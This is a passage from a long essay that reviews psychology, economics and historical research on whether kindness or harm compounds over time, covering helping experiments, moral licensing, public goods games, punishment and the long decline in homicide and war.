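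Aknin and colleagues (2020), in *Does spending money on others promote happiness?*, ran three much larger experiments and registered their methods and predictions in advance. In the first, 712 students bought something for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for a stranger reported feeling happier at that moment. In the second, 1,950 adults recalled spending money on themselves or on someone else, and recalling generosity made them no happier. The researchers suspected that people had not engaged with the task, so they changed it slightly and tried again with 5,199 adults. This time, recalling generosity made people a little happier. The first experiment is the most relevant to habits, because habits form through acts rather than recollections.

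For a habit, it matters more whether regular kindness keeps feeling good. In *Using prosocial behavior to safeguard mental health and foster emotional well-being*, Miles, Andiappan and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 1,234 people in the United States and Canada to do kind acts, treat themselves or do something neutral, three times a week for three weeks. The kind group did not end up happier, less anxious or less depressed than the other two groups, or more convinced that their lives were valuable. When the researchers controlled more tightly for whether people had followed the instructions, kind acts seemed to reduce anxiety slightly and make life feel slightly more valuable than neutral acts did. They had not planned that analysis, so it needs repeating.

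Helping therefore probably feels good, but the effect is small and depends on the circumstances. These experiments compare helping with self-indulgence or neutral activity, never with hurting someone, so they cannot show that kindness is more rewarding than cruelty.

### Whether the feeling leads back to helping

*The Relations Among Prosocial Behavior, Life Satisfaction, and Hedonic Balance* (Gregori, Lopéz‐Pérez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prosocial behavior improves well-being and vice versa. Each evening for ten days, 338 students in Italy and Spain reported how much they had helped, comforted and shared, how satisfied they were with their lives, and how they felt. The study compared each student's days with that student's own average, because people who are always both cheerful and generous could otherwise make it look as if one caused the other.

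When students helped more than usual one day, they tended to help more than usual the next day (a coefficient of about 0.30) and to be slightly more satisfied (about 0.07). But being more satisfied than usual did not predict more helping the next day (about −0.01), and helping did not predict the next day's mood.

A coefficient of 0.30 means that about 30% of the extra helpfulness remains a day later. After two days 9% remains, and after three less than 3%. For the boost to compound, the coefficient would have to be above 1. Even if satisfaction led to helping as strongly as helping leads to satisfaction, this indirect effect would add only 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.005, two days later. After an unusually helpful day, people therefore stay slightly more helpful for a day or two and then return to normal. Ten days is too short to show whether a person's normal level rises over the years, and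 the analysis treats that level as fixed. A second group of 260 students, who answered once a week for five weeks, showed no consistent effect in either direction.

Moods may also affect behavior too quickly for a daily survey to detect. Gregori and colleagues cite research by Snippe and colleagues, who questioned adults three times a day for thirty days. Good moods predicted more helping later (0.06), and helping predicted better moods (0.11), so the two did reinforce each other, though weakly.

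Long-term evidence is easy to overstate. *The unique role of meaning in life* describes happiness and helping as a positive feedback loop and cites, among other work, a survey in which Thoits and Hewitt asked people twice about volunteering and well-being. According to Gregori and colleagues, volunteering in that survey predicted later good feelings at 0.19, but good feelings predicted later volunteering at only 0.01. Most long-term surveys also don't separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people.

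Kindness might instead strengthen itself through how other people respond. *Kindness Counts* describes an experiment in which children aged 9 to 11 spent four weeks doing either kind acts or pleasant activities. The kind acts made them more popular with their classmates. A popular child has more friends to be kind to, so popularity could help the habit grow. However, the experiment did not measure whether the popular children later became kinder.

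### Whether one good act leads to another

A good deed could affect a person's next decision without changing their mood. Psychologists have proposed two opposite effects. People who have just behaved well may feel free to behave worse, which is called moral licensing, or they may keep behaving well, which is called moral consistency.

Monin and Miller (2001) found that people who had just rejected openly prejudiced statements were more likely to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision, by 0.87 standard deviations. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 3,286 people, the difference was 0.15. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined many experiments on this effect, known as moral licensing, and estimated its average size at 0.31, but included only experiments whose researchers had predicted it.

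*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) dropped that restriction. It combined 217 results on what people do after a good act (31,242 participants) and 132 on what they do after a bad one (14,443 participants). The acts could be real, remembered or imagined. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| First act | When the next choice is about doing something good | When the next choice is about doing something bad |
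|---|---|---|
| Good | More good behaviour after a small request for help (0.44), otherwise no clear change | More bad behaviour (0.25) |
| Bad | More good behaviour (0.27) | No clear change |

Researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished, which inflates averages like these. When Ferguson and colleagues corrected for this, the 0.25 for licensing fell to about zero, and the 0.27 might be zero as well. Such corrections can overshoot, so the researchers treat the original figures as upper limits.

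The 0.44 figure held up better. It comes from "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which someone asks for a small favour and then a larger one. For example, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. This looks more like compounding than anything else in the table, because a small act makes a bigger one more likely. But somebody has to ask each time, and the experiments stop after the second request, so they don't show whether people would agree to a third or fourth.

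If harmful habits strengthened themselves from one act to the next, people who had just done something bad should do more of it. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable sign of that (lower right-hand cell). The evidence is limited, though, because only 18 of the 132 results concern further bad behaviour and researchers can ethically arrange only minor misdeeds.

Being watched seems to affect licensing. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for missing results, the researchers estimated licensing at 0.51 when someone was watching and −0.01 when nobody was. They conclude that licensing has more to do with reputation than with a private sense of having earned credit. If so, it would hold kindness back mainly in public, which is also where kindness wins the most approval. But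 the person who asks for a favour in a foot-in-the-door experiment is watching too, so an audience cannot alone determine whether people ease off or continue.

### Whether a habit carries over

The softmax example did not show how much of what a child learns at home carries over to the playground. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) tested this in *Habits of Virtue* by creating two small societies in the laboratory.

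In both, 96 participants repeatedly played a game in pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 4 units, and if neither did, each earned 1. In the cooperative society, someone who betrayed a cooperating partner earned 5 and the partner earned nothing. Each pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another round, so pairs played eight rounds on average. Against a partner who copies your last move, always cooperating earns about 32 units and always betraying about 12. In the selfish society, betraying a cooperating partner earned 6, and a pair had only a 1 in 8 chance of playing another round. Against the same kind of partner, cooperating there earns about 4.6 units and betraying about 6.1.

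People learned to cooperate in one society and to betray in the other. Everyone then played new games once each with anonymous partners. In one game, they could give part of 100 units to someone who had no say in the matter. Those from the cooperative society gave away 22.7% on average, and those from the selfish one 9.5%. The two societies had started with different sums, so the cooperators were not giving more because they had earned more. Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the test online with 237 people, using recipients who had taken no part in the earlier games, and the averages were 27.4% and 16.5%. In a separate experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative society were also more willing to pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person.

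The transfer seems to work through habit. In the first experiment, it was clear among the 65 people who got at least one of three trick questions wrong, but not among the 31 who answered all three correctly and were perhaps more inclined to stop and think.

This is good evidence that habits carry over to new situations, at least for a few minutes. The first experiment had only six sessions, and the researchers assigned whole sessions to one society or the other, so the online repeat adds a lot of support. Neither society was neutral, so the cooperative one may have made people more generous, the selfish one may have made them meaner, or both. Selfish habits may carry over just as easily as kind ones.

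### Character over decades

If kindness compounds slowly, the effects might show up only over decades. The personality trait closest to kindness is agreeableness, which covers warmth, trust and willingness to cooperate. In 2006, Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer combined 92 samples of people followed over time. Conscientiousness and emotional stability rose, especially between the ages of 20 and 40, but agreeableness changed reliably only late in life. A much larger review by Bleidorn and colleagues in 2022 found that personality changes slightly less over a lifetime than researchers had earlier estimated.

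Neither result looks like rapid compounding, though averages cannot rule it out. If agreeableness strengthened itself, people who started slightly above average should move further above it over time. The average could still stay flat if some people became much kinder and others much harsher. It could also rise without any feedback, for instance because people calm down when they have children.

Evidence on generosity comes largely from comparing people of different ages at one time. In a 2021 review of such experiments, Sparrow and colleagues found that older adults tended to behave more altruistically than younger ones. But older people often have more money to spare, and they grew up in a different period. If people born in 1950 had always been more generous than people born in 2000, a survey today would find the same gap even though nobody had changed. *How helping others helps us* reports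 that people who regularly help others tend to live longer, so some of the less generous members of the older generation may have died before they could take part.

Following the same people over time avoids most of these problems. But personality researchers usually ask people to describe themselves, and someone may come to think of herself as kinder without giving more to others.

### How early aggression closes off other paths

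Psychologists have a detailed account of how harmful habits could strengthen themselves. Gerald Patterson, who studied aggressive children and their families, described exchanges such as a mother telling her son to clear the table and the son shouting until she gives up. Shouting gets him out of the chore and giving up gets her some peace, so both learn to do the same next time.

In 1993, Terrie Moffitt proposed that antisocial behaviour follows two main paths, drawing on a study that has followed 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. On the "life-course-persistent" path, a small group of children, often with learning or attention problems and difficult homes, behave badly from early childhood into adulthood. On the "adolescence-limited" path, other teenagers copy this group for a few years to feel grown up, then stop once they have better options as adults.

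Moffitt thought that early aggression lasts partly because it limits a child's alternatives. Other children avoid an aggressive boy, so he gets little practice at making friends. He falls behind at school, which later limits the jobs he can get. Someone who first becomes aggressive at 15 already has friends and some schooling to return to, unless a criminal record or an addiction prevents him. In the softmax model, losing the rewards of cooperation can make someone more likely to cause harm, even if causing harm is no more rewarding than before.

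In 2007, Odgers and colleagues sorted 526 males from the Dunedin study by their conduct problems between childhood and early adulthood:

| Path | Share of males |
|---|---|
| Problems from childhood onwards | 10.5% |
| Problems starting in adolescence | 19.6% |
| Problems in childhood only | 24.3% |
| Few problems throughout | 45.6% |

About 35% of the boys had problems in childhood, but for roughly seven in ten of them the problems stopped. An early start therefore does not usually lead to lasting problems. Men on Moffitt's second path, whose problems began in adolescence, still had some difficulties at 32, though fewer than the persistent group, so this path is less harmless than its name suggests.

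Even in the persistent group, one bad act may not have caused the next. A boy whose tendency to violence stayed equally strong all his life would get into trouble at 8 and again at 28, even if the earlier acts did nothing to strengthen it. This is a serious possibility because callousness is heritable. To show that bad acts reinforce the tendency, researchers have to intervene and see what follows.

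In a 2015 study, Aizer and Doyle used records of more than 35,000 young offenders in Chicago, where courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges locked up more children than others. By comparing similar children who got different judges, they estimated that detention cut the chance of finishing high school by about 13 percentage points and raised the chance of going to prison as an adult by about 23 points. This is strong evidence that losing other opportunities can lead to more crime. But the court's response closed off those opportunities, and a more lenient judge could have prevented that.

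### How much one bad event counts

A single bad experience may also change a habit more than a single good one. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (2001), Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Finkenauer and Vohs reviewed research on relationships, emotions, learning and first impressions, and found that bad events affected people more than comparable good ones in nearly every area. In one diary study they cite, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, but a good day did not raise it.

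They added that good events can still outweigh bad ones by outnumbering them. Their examples include the marriage researcher John Gottman's proposal that a relationship needs at least five good interactions for every bad one.

"Bad" here means unpleasant, not cruel, so it is not obvious which habits the asymmetry favours. Suppose an act goes well with probability p, and a bad result counts w times as much as a good one. The act is worth repeating on balance if

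p > w(1 − p), which means p > w / (1 + w)

If a bad outcome weighs three times as much as a good one (w = 3), a habit has to go well more than 75% of the time to strengthen. If it weighs five times as much (w = 5), the threshold is 83%. A woman whose offers of help are welcome four times in five would keep offering in the first case and gradually stop in the second. The same is true of a bully whose victims give in as often. The asymmetry works against whichever habit goes wrong more often. That might favour kindness, since people are more likely to resist a threat than to reject a favour. But someone who stops offering help after one painful rebuff won't learn that such rebuffs are unusual.

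Later researchers have questioned parts of the finding. Alves, Koch and Unkelbach argued in 2017 that good things tend to resemble one another while bad things differ, so bad events may stand out because they are more varied and not because minds give them extra weight. In 2018, Siegel and colleagues found that people changed their minds more readily about strangers who had behaved badly than about those who had behaved well, whereas Baumeister and colleagues had concluded that bad impressions are harder to shift. Research on memory also suggests that unpleasant feelings about past events usually fade faster than pleasant ones, so a rebuff may matter less after ten years than after a day.

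### Which links show growth

None of the research on kindness shows that a one-off boost makes people increasingly kinder than those who didn't receive it, as compounding requires. Extra helpfulness fades within days, while agreeableness stays mostly stable and rises modestly late in life. In foot-in-the-door experiments, agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, but the experiments stop after that one step. No one has tested whether a cooperative habit learned in the laboratory lasts even until the next morning.

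Harmful habits come closer to strengthening themselves, because detention in childhood leads to lost schooling and more prison later. But this shows one setback leading to another, not a growing wish to hurt people, and most boys with early conduct problems outgrow them. Kindness could have a similar effect if early popularity brought friends, better jobs and more chances to help. Researchers could test this by following children who did kind acts in an experiment like the one in *Kindness Counts* into adulthood and comparing them with classmates who did only pleasant activities.

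## Whether kindness spreads between people faster than harm

Kindness that fades from one person within days could still grow across a population if it reached enough other people first, and so could selfishness. To compare the two, researchers can treat some people well and others badly, then watch how each group treats someone new.

### Passing on greed and generosity

Gray, Ward and Norton (2014), in *Paying It Forward*, compared how kindness and harm spread in five experiments. In the first, they recruited 100 people at subway stations and tourist areas. Seventy-five of them opened an envelope and learned that a stranger had divided $6 and left them nothing, half or all of it. These participants then divided another $6 between themselves and a new stranger. The other 25 skipped this first step and only divided $6.

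In a study by Gray and colleagues, people who had received nothing gave an average of $1.36, those who had received $3 gave $3.38, and those who had received $6 gave $3.71. The researchers measured how faithfully people passed on their treatment by the gap between what they received and what they gave. The gap was smaller after greed (receiving nothing) than after generosity (receiving $6), at $1.36 compared with $2.29, so they concluded that greed spreads more.

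That measure is biased towards their conclusion. A man who always gives $2 has a gap of $2 after greed and $4 after generosity, although neither affected what he gave. A fairer comparison is with people who hadn't been recipients first. They gave more than the victims of greed and less than the recipients of generosity, so both greed and generosity affected giving. But receiving all $6 had hardly more effect than receiving half.

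The table shows what would happen along a chain of people if each responded like the average participant and responses changed evenly between the three amounts tested.

| Person in the chain | Receives, if the chain starts with greed | Receives, if it starts with generosity |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $6 |
| Second | $1.36 | $3.71 |
| Third | $2.28 | $3.46 |
| Fourth | $2.89 | $3.43 |
| Fifth | $3.31 | $3.43 |

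Both chains settle at about $3.43, so neither greed nor generosity compounds. But greed takes about four steps to wear off, while most of the extra generosity is gone after one.

The difference matters more if each person then deals with two others. The first victim of greed gets $3.43 less than the settled amount. Two steps later, four people are short by about $4.60 in total, and the total shrinks only after that. The total surplus from generosity falls immediately, from $2.57 to $0.57. These numbers are rough because each average comes from only about 25 people.

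An experiment with chores gives better evidence of an asymmetry. Ninety-six people divided eight tasks between themselves and a stranger. Four tasks were fairly pleasant, such as free association, and four involved circling the vowels in dense Italian prose. People whom a previous participant had left with only the dull tasks gave the next person about one pleasant task, while those who had received an equal or generous split gave about two. This time, people who hadn't received a split from anyone gave reliably more than those who had been treated greedily, but not reliably less than those who had been treated generously.

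Bad moods seem to lead people to pass greed on. In the last experiment, 165 people looked at either abstract art or cartoons between receiving their tasks and dividing new ones. Among people who had received a greedy split, those who saw the art passed on an average of 0.37 pleasant tasks out of two, while those who saw cartoons passed on 0.78, about as many as people who had received a generous split. Cheering people up therefore stopped them from passing greed on, but it did not make recipients of generosity any more generous.

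Whether kindness spreads in these experiments depends partly on what counts as kindness. Gray and colleagues call a gift generous only if it is more than half the money, whereas economists often count any gift to a stranger. By the economists' definition, the people who received $3 were treated kindly, and they passed on slightly more than they got. Fair treatment seems to spread well, and generosity beyond that adds little.

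Dimant (2019), in *Contagion of pro- and anti-social behavior among peers*, also found that antisocial behaviour is generally more contagious than prosocial behaviour. The spread of antisocial behaviour increased more with closeness between peers than the spread of prosocial behaviour did. People who were already antisocial were the most easily influenced by antisocial peers, which could help harmful behaviour grow inside a small group even if most people resist it.

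### The public goods game

In these experiments, people could not respond to whoever had treated them badly. Longer experiments let the same people deal with one another repeatedly, usually in a public goods game. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a version in which four players each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. The experimenters multiply the total by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player. Someone who contributes c tokens earns

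20 − c + 0.4 × (total contributions)

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | | 20 |

All four players earn more if everyone contributes than if nobody does. But a player who contributes a token loses 0.6 and gives the other three a total of 1.2, so each player earns more by keeping the token.

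Herrmann and colleagues ran ten rounds of a public goods game with students in 16 cities, and contributions fell almost everywhere. One likely reason is that people stop giving when others take advantage of them. Fehr and Gächter noted in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) that many people strongly dislike being the "sucker".

In a simple model of a four-player group, one player who never contributes can quickly reduce what the others give. Suppose each of the other three contributes the average of what their three groupmates gave in the previous round. If they start at 20 tokens each, they give 13.3 in the second round, 8.9 in the third and about 4 in the fifth.

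Matching can raise contributions just as well as it lowers them. If the fourth player always contributes 20 and the other three start at nothing, the three give 6.7 each in the second round, 11.1 in the third and 16 in the fifth. Copying alone therefore favours neither giving nor taking. But in every round, a player who never gives earns more than the other three and a player who always gives earns less, so it is easier to keep taking than to keep giving.

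In 2010, James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis reported that cooperation spreads from person to person. They reanalysed public goods games in which players joined new groups after every round. If Ann gives a lot, her groupmate Ben may give more in the next round, when he is grouped with Carla, and Carla may then give more in the round after that. Fowler and Christakis found this effect up to three steps from the first giver.

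Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, questioned what counts as a step between people in the earlier experiment. The same people played in every round, each time with different neighbours, so some of the apparent distance between two people is the distance between one person's earlier and later rounds. In Suri and Watts's experiments, each player kept the same neighbours throughout, and cooperation did not spread. The two designs differ too much for this to refute the earlier result, but it makes a general "three degrees" rule hard to defend. Even a real cascade would not favour kindness if players passed on stinginess in the same way.

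### What punishment changes

Punishment can make free riding less profitable. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton in which 207 people played in fixed groups of three for 10 or 50 rounds. Each contributed token paid 0.5 tokens to every member. In some groups, a player could give up one token to take three from another player.

Over 10 rounds, players who could punish contributed about 3.6 more tokens per round than those who couldn't, but earned 4.7 fewer. Over 50 rounds, they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more.

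Larger gains from contributions and smaller losses from punishment in the long game help explain the reversal. When all three members each contribute one extra token, each gains half a token, so the extra contributions were worth about 1.8 tokens a round to each player in the short game and 4.8 in the long one. Punishment must have used up roughly 6.5 tokens per player per round in the short game, but only about 1.8 in the long one.

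Players who knew the game would last 50 rounds contributed more and punished less from the start. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a press release from the University of Nottingham, the possibility of punishment was enough to keep most people contributing. Some players punished free riders even in the final round, when they could gain nothing from it. The release attributes this to emotion, which would also explain why the threat of punishment was credible.

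This design protected punishers from revenge, because nobody knew who had punished whom. Engelmann and Nikiforakis removed that protection in *In the long-run we are all dead* (2012). They had 120 students in Melbourne play the four-person game for 30 rounds. In one version, nobody could punish. In another, players had one anonymous chance to punish after each round. In the third, they could see who had punished them and strike back, for as long as anyone wanted to continue. The table gives averages for the last 15 rounds.

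| Version | Tokens contributed | Tokens earned |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous chance to punish | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Retaliation possible | 12.5 | 24.3 |

Players who could retaliate still contributed far more than players in games without punishment, but they did not earn reliably more, because some got into feuds and the cost of punishment did not fall. But each version had only ten groups, and the difference in earnings between the two kinds of punishment could be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that feuds can use up the gains from cooperation than that they usually do.

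Mistakes can have a similar effect. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that when players could see one another's contributions only imperfectly, ordinary punishment lowered earnings even in long games. Very severe punishment brought earnings back to about what they were with no punishment. When players could see contributions perfectly, harsher punishment raised both contributions and earnings.

Punishment may also affect how far cooperation spreads. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) reports that cooperation spread from person to person under every arrangement, but lasted longer and spread further when punishing cost little and had a large effect. Like the study by Fowler and Christakis, this one treated a laboratory experiment as a network. The result suggests that the rules of a game can determine whether one person's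 cooperation influences others much.

### Punishing the people who cooperate

Players can also use punishment against cooperators. Herrmann and colleagues let 1,120 students spend one token to take three from another player. In some cities, students punished almost only free riders, but in others they punished players who had contributed more than themselves as harshly as those who had contributed less.

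| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though only weakly in some, and had no clear effect in the other five. Students contributed less in cities where they more often punished people who gave as much as they did or more (a correlation of −0.90).

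Revenge explains some of this antisocial punishment. Free riders who lost tokens to punishment in one round often retaliated in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Some players may also have resented anyone who made them look selfish, or wanted to finish ahead of the others.

Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people who trust the courts are less inclined to take revenge. The study had only one group of students per city, so these factors are hard to separate from everything else that differs between countries. Still, the results show that studies from Boston or Zurich are a poor guide to the effects of punishment elsewhere.

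If cooperation compounds, an early lead should grow, and the same experiment allows a rough test of this. After Herrmann and colleagues controlled for punishment, a group that contributed one token more than another in the first round was only about 0.7 to 0.8 tokens ahead later. Early cooperation therefore mostly lasted but did not build on itself. The test is rough because groups that started higher may have contained more generous people, and because nobody could contribute more than 20 tokens.

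### A month of cooperation and betrayal

Even 50 rounds take only an hour or two, so people might still learn to be selfish if they had more time. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) followed 94 people who played a prisoner's dilemma online for 20 weekdays. In each round, two players each chose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, the betrayer earned 7 and the other earned 1. Players got a new random partner after every ten rounds, up to 400 times.

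Betraying in the tenth round is tempting because the partner has no later round in which to respond. If both players expect that betrayal, they have less reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and then in the eighth. Carried back to the first round, this reasoning could prevent any cooperation.

For about a week, cooperation seemed to be declining, as the first betrayal came earlier each day. Then the first betrayal stopped coming earlier. On average, players cooperated more than 84% of the time over the month.

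Mao and colleagues attribute the cooperation to 36 of the 94 players, who almost always cooperated until their partner betrayed them. From the second day on, these players earned less than everyone else but kept cooperating in this way. Some later said they cared about their partner or about fairness, while others said they thought cooperation paid in the long run.

The payoffs show how a minority can hold back the others. Suppose a fraction a of players are steady cooperators, who betray only after a partner betrays them, and everyone else betrays from the first round. A newcomer is choosing between two plans:

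- Betray from the start, which earns 7 + 9 × 3 = 34 points against a steady cooperator and 10 × 3 = 30 against anyone else.
- Cooperate until the last round unless betrayed, which earns 9 × 5 + 7 = 52 points against a steady cooperator and 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 against anyone else.

The second plan gains 18 points against steady cooperators and loses 2 against the rest, so it is better if

18a > 2(1 − a), which means a > 10%

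Mao and colleagues found the same threshold when they simulated players who learn from experience. Cooperation collapsed entirely when fewer than about 10% of players were steady cooperators, but it held for at least 4,000 games when 40% were, as in the experiment.

Above the threshold, even selfish players do better by cooperating for most of the game, so a few people's kindness can change how everyone behaves. But the number of steady cooperators did not grow. Some players started as steady cooperators and gave up after partners repeatedly cheated them in the last rounds, and Mao and colleagues saw no comparable movement from selfishness to steady cooperation. In this experiment, then, prosocial motives persisted in a minority and supported cooperation among the rest without spreading to them.

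The players were also unusually cooperative from the start, perhaps because they could guess they would meet the same people again. In a larger population of strangers, the minority might be smaller or give up sooner.

### When cooperators find each other

The players in Mao and colleagues' study could not choose their partners or look up anyone's record. People outside the laboratory often can, and this may increase cooperation more than copying does.

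Take a single round with the same payoffs. If a cooperator has a chance q of meeting another cooperator, and a betrayer has a chance s of meeting one, their average earnings are:

- cooperator: 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q
- betrayer: 7s + 3(1 − s) = 3 + 4s

With random partners, q and s are the same, so betrayers always earn 2 points more. Cooperators come out ahead only if q is more than 50 percentage points higher than s. Suppose half the population cooperates, and people know enough about one another that 80% of cooperators' partners are cooperators, compared with 20% of betrayers' partners. Cooperators then earn 4.2 points and betrayers 3.8. If the figures are 70% and 30%, cooperators earn 3.8 and betrayers 4.2. If people copy whoever earns more, cooperation spreads in the first case and betrayal in the second.

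Reputation helps cooperators find each other, but only if it is accurate. A betrayer who can move to a new town or hide what he did can still find cooperative partners, which raises s. Cooperators therefore gain most where people meet repeatedly and can see what others do. When meetings are repeated, cooperators also need less sorting, because they can stop cooperating with someone who betrays them.

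When cooperators avoid betrayers, this sorting leaves the betrayers mostly with one another. Dimant's results suggest that antisocial people are the most likely to pick up worse behaviour from antisocial company, so cooperation could grow in most of a population while a small, excluded part becomes more harmful. People who cooperate with one another may also be unkind to outsiders. Raiders who share their loot, for example, do better too when they can choose partners who won't cheat them.

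## Whether societies accumulate prosocial norms over centuries

The longest of these games lasted only a month. In a real society, norms pass through many generations, so slow growth has time to become visible. Medieval courts kept records of killings, which can serve as indirect evidence since nobody measured kindness at the time.

### Seven centuries of homicide

In 1278, royal judges in London recorded 145 homicides from the previous 25 years. That is about six a year in a city of perhaps 40,000, or an annual rate of 15 per 100,000 people. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combined about 390 local estimates of this kind with modern national statistics from ten countries.

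| Period | Homicides in Europe per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

Between the 15th century and the 20th, the rate fell by a factor of about 29, halving roughly once a century. The fall began in the north-west and spread outwards. In the early 19th century, Italy's rate was still about 18, compared with 2 in England.

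The early figures are rough, but errors in them probably don't explain the fall. Perhaps only a tenth of homicides in late medieval and early modern Amsterdam led to a suspect appearing in court, so estimates based on court records may be too low. Medicine is a more serious problem, because doctors now save many victims who would once have died. In mid-19th-century New York, about half of homicide victims survived for more than a day, and modern doctors could save most people with such injuries. But doubling the 20th-century rate to account for modern medicine would still leave it at about a fifteenth of the 15th-century rate.

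It is harder to tell whether people's motives changed. Most of the fall in homicide came from fewer fights between men in public places. Many historians follow the sociologist Norbert Elias, who thought people learned self-control as states took over the use of force and trade made them depend on each other. But a man who stops carrying a knife because he fears execution becomes less dangerous without necessarily becoming kinder. Eisner adds that researchers mostly developed their explanations after seeing the trend.

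A rate that halves every century is consistent with either compounding or saturation. Once nearly everyone accepts a compounding norm, the share who still reject it shrinks by an almost constant percentage each period. The reward-learning rule for V, which saturates, produces the same pattern because each step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The two differ most at the start, when a compounding norm spreads slowly and then faster, while a saturating one spreads fastest at first. The medieval records are too patchy to show which happened.

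The trend also reversed for a while. Homicide rates were higher in 1975–94 than in 1950–74 in all five regions that Eisner compared, and in England they rose from 0.7 to 1.2. Eisner suggests in *Modernity Strikes Back?* that changing cultural ideals about how to live may explain both the long fall and this rise. If so, a culture can lose in a generation some of what it gained over centuries. The rise did not continue. Western Europe's rate is now around 1, according to figures reproduced in Human Progress' *Homicide rates have declined dramatically over the centuries*.

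### Whether war has declined too

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined, including torture, slavery and war. He estimated that violence caused about 15% of deaths at the prehistoric sites he examined, but only about 3% of deaths in the 20th century, even with its world wars and genocides. Critics object that his sample includes too many unusually violent sites. Pinker attributes the decline partly to reasoning, which he says leads people to widen their concern for others. This resembles Amodei's view that fairness is cumulative.

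War is the most disputed part of this claim, because a few huge wars account for so many of the deaths. Suppose ordinary wars kill 100,000 people a year and a huge war kills 50 million once a century on average. The long-run average is then 600,000 deaths a year. But if huge wars happen at random, an 80-year period has about a 45% chance of containing none, and anyone who measured only such a period would put the average at 100,000.

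Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) examines 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. It estimates that the true average death toll of such conflicts is at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record, because the record is too short to include the worst that could happen. It finds no trend over the past 500 years in how often large wars occur. Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019), which covers the period since 1815, similarly finds no general decline in how deadly wars become. It finds only one lasting fall in how readily states start conflicts, which came after the Cold War.

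Comparisons with the distant past also depend on how researchers count deaths. Pinker adjusts death tolls for the size of the world's population. By one estimate, the An Lushan rebellion in 8th-century China killed 13 million people, equivalent to about 390 million in 2015. The Second World War killed an estimated 73 million people, equivalent to about 230 million. But Cirillo and Taleb warn that the rebellion's true toll could be a tenth of that estimate, which relies partly on tax records, because the officials who kept them may have died or fled. The rebellion would then be equivalent to 39 million deaths.

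Pinker answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism by saying he had never claimed that huge wars were impossible or that peace was bound to last. War is also only part of his evidence, so he could be wrong about war and still be right about homicide or torture.

Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* offers a further defence. Suppose that in 1945 the average time between wars with over 10 million deaths rose from 100 years to 500. If such wars occur at random, the chance of avoiding them for t years is e^(−t/100) at the old rate and e^(−t/500) at the new one.

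| Years without a huge war | Chance at the old rate | Chance at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 45% | 85% |
| 300 | 5% | 55% |

Eighty years of peace between the great powers would be unremarkable at either rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1945 should now give the lower one a probability of about 65%. The old rate would look implausible only after about 300 years without a huge war. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a later paper by Cirillo and Taleb, concludes that there is "no statistical basis" for claiming that times are different. Data on the timing and size of wars may indeed provide no such basis, but they also cannot show that the risk has stayed the same. Anyone who thinks it has fallen needs other evidence, for example that trade or nuclear weapons make leaders more cautious.

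Recent conflict figures are evidence against steady progress. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports that states were involved in 65 armed conflicts in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed around 244,600 people, though *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), which uses data from the same programme, gives a total above 255,000. Killings of civilians by governments and armed groups rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, mainly because of massacres in Sudan.

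The toll for 2025 is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, far below the average of over 500 a year during the Second World War, though the wartime figure also includes many deaths from hunger and disease. Neither eight good decades nor one bad year is enough to prove whether the risk of war has fallen.

### Fairness towards strangers

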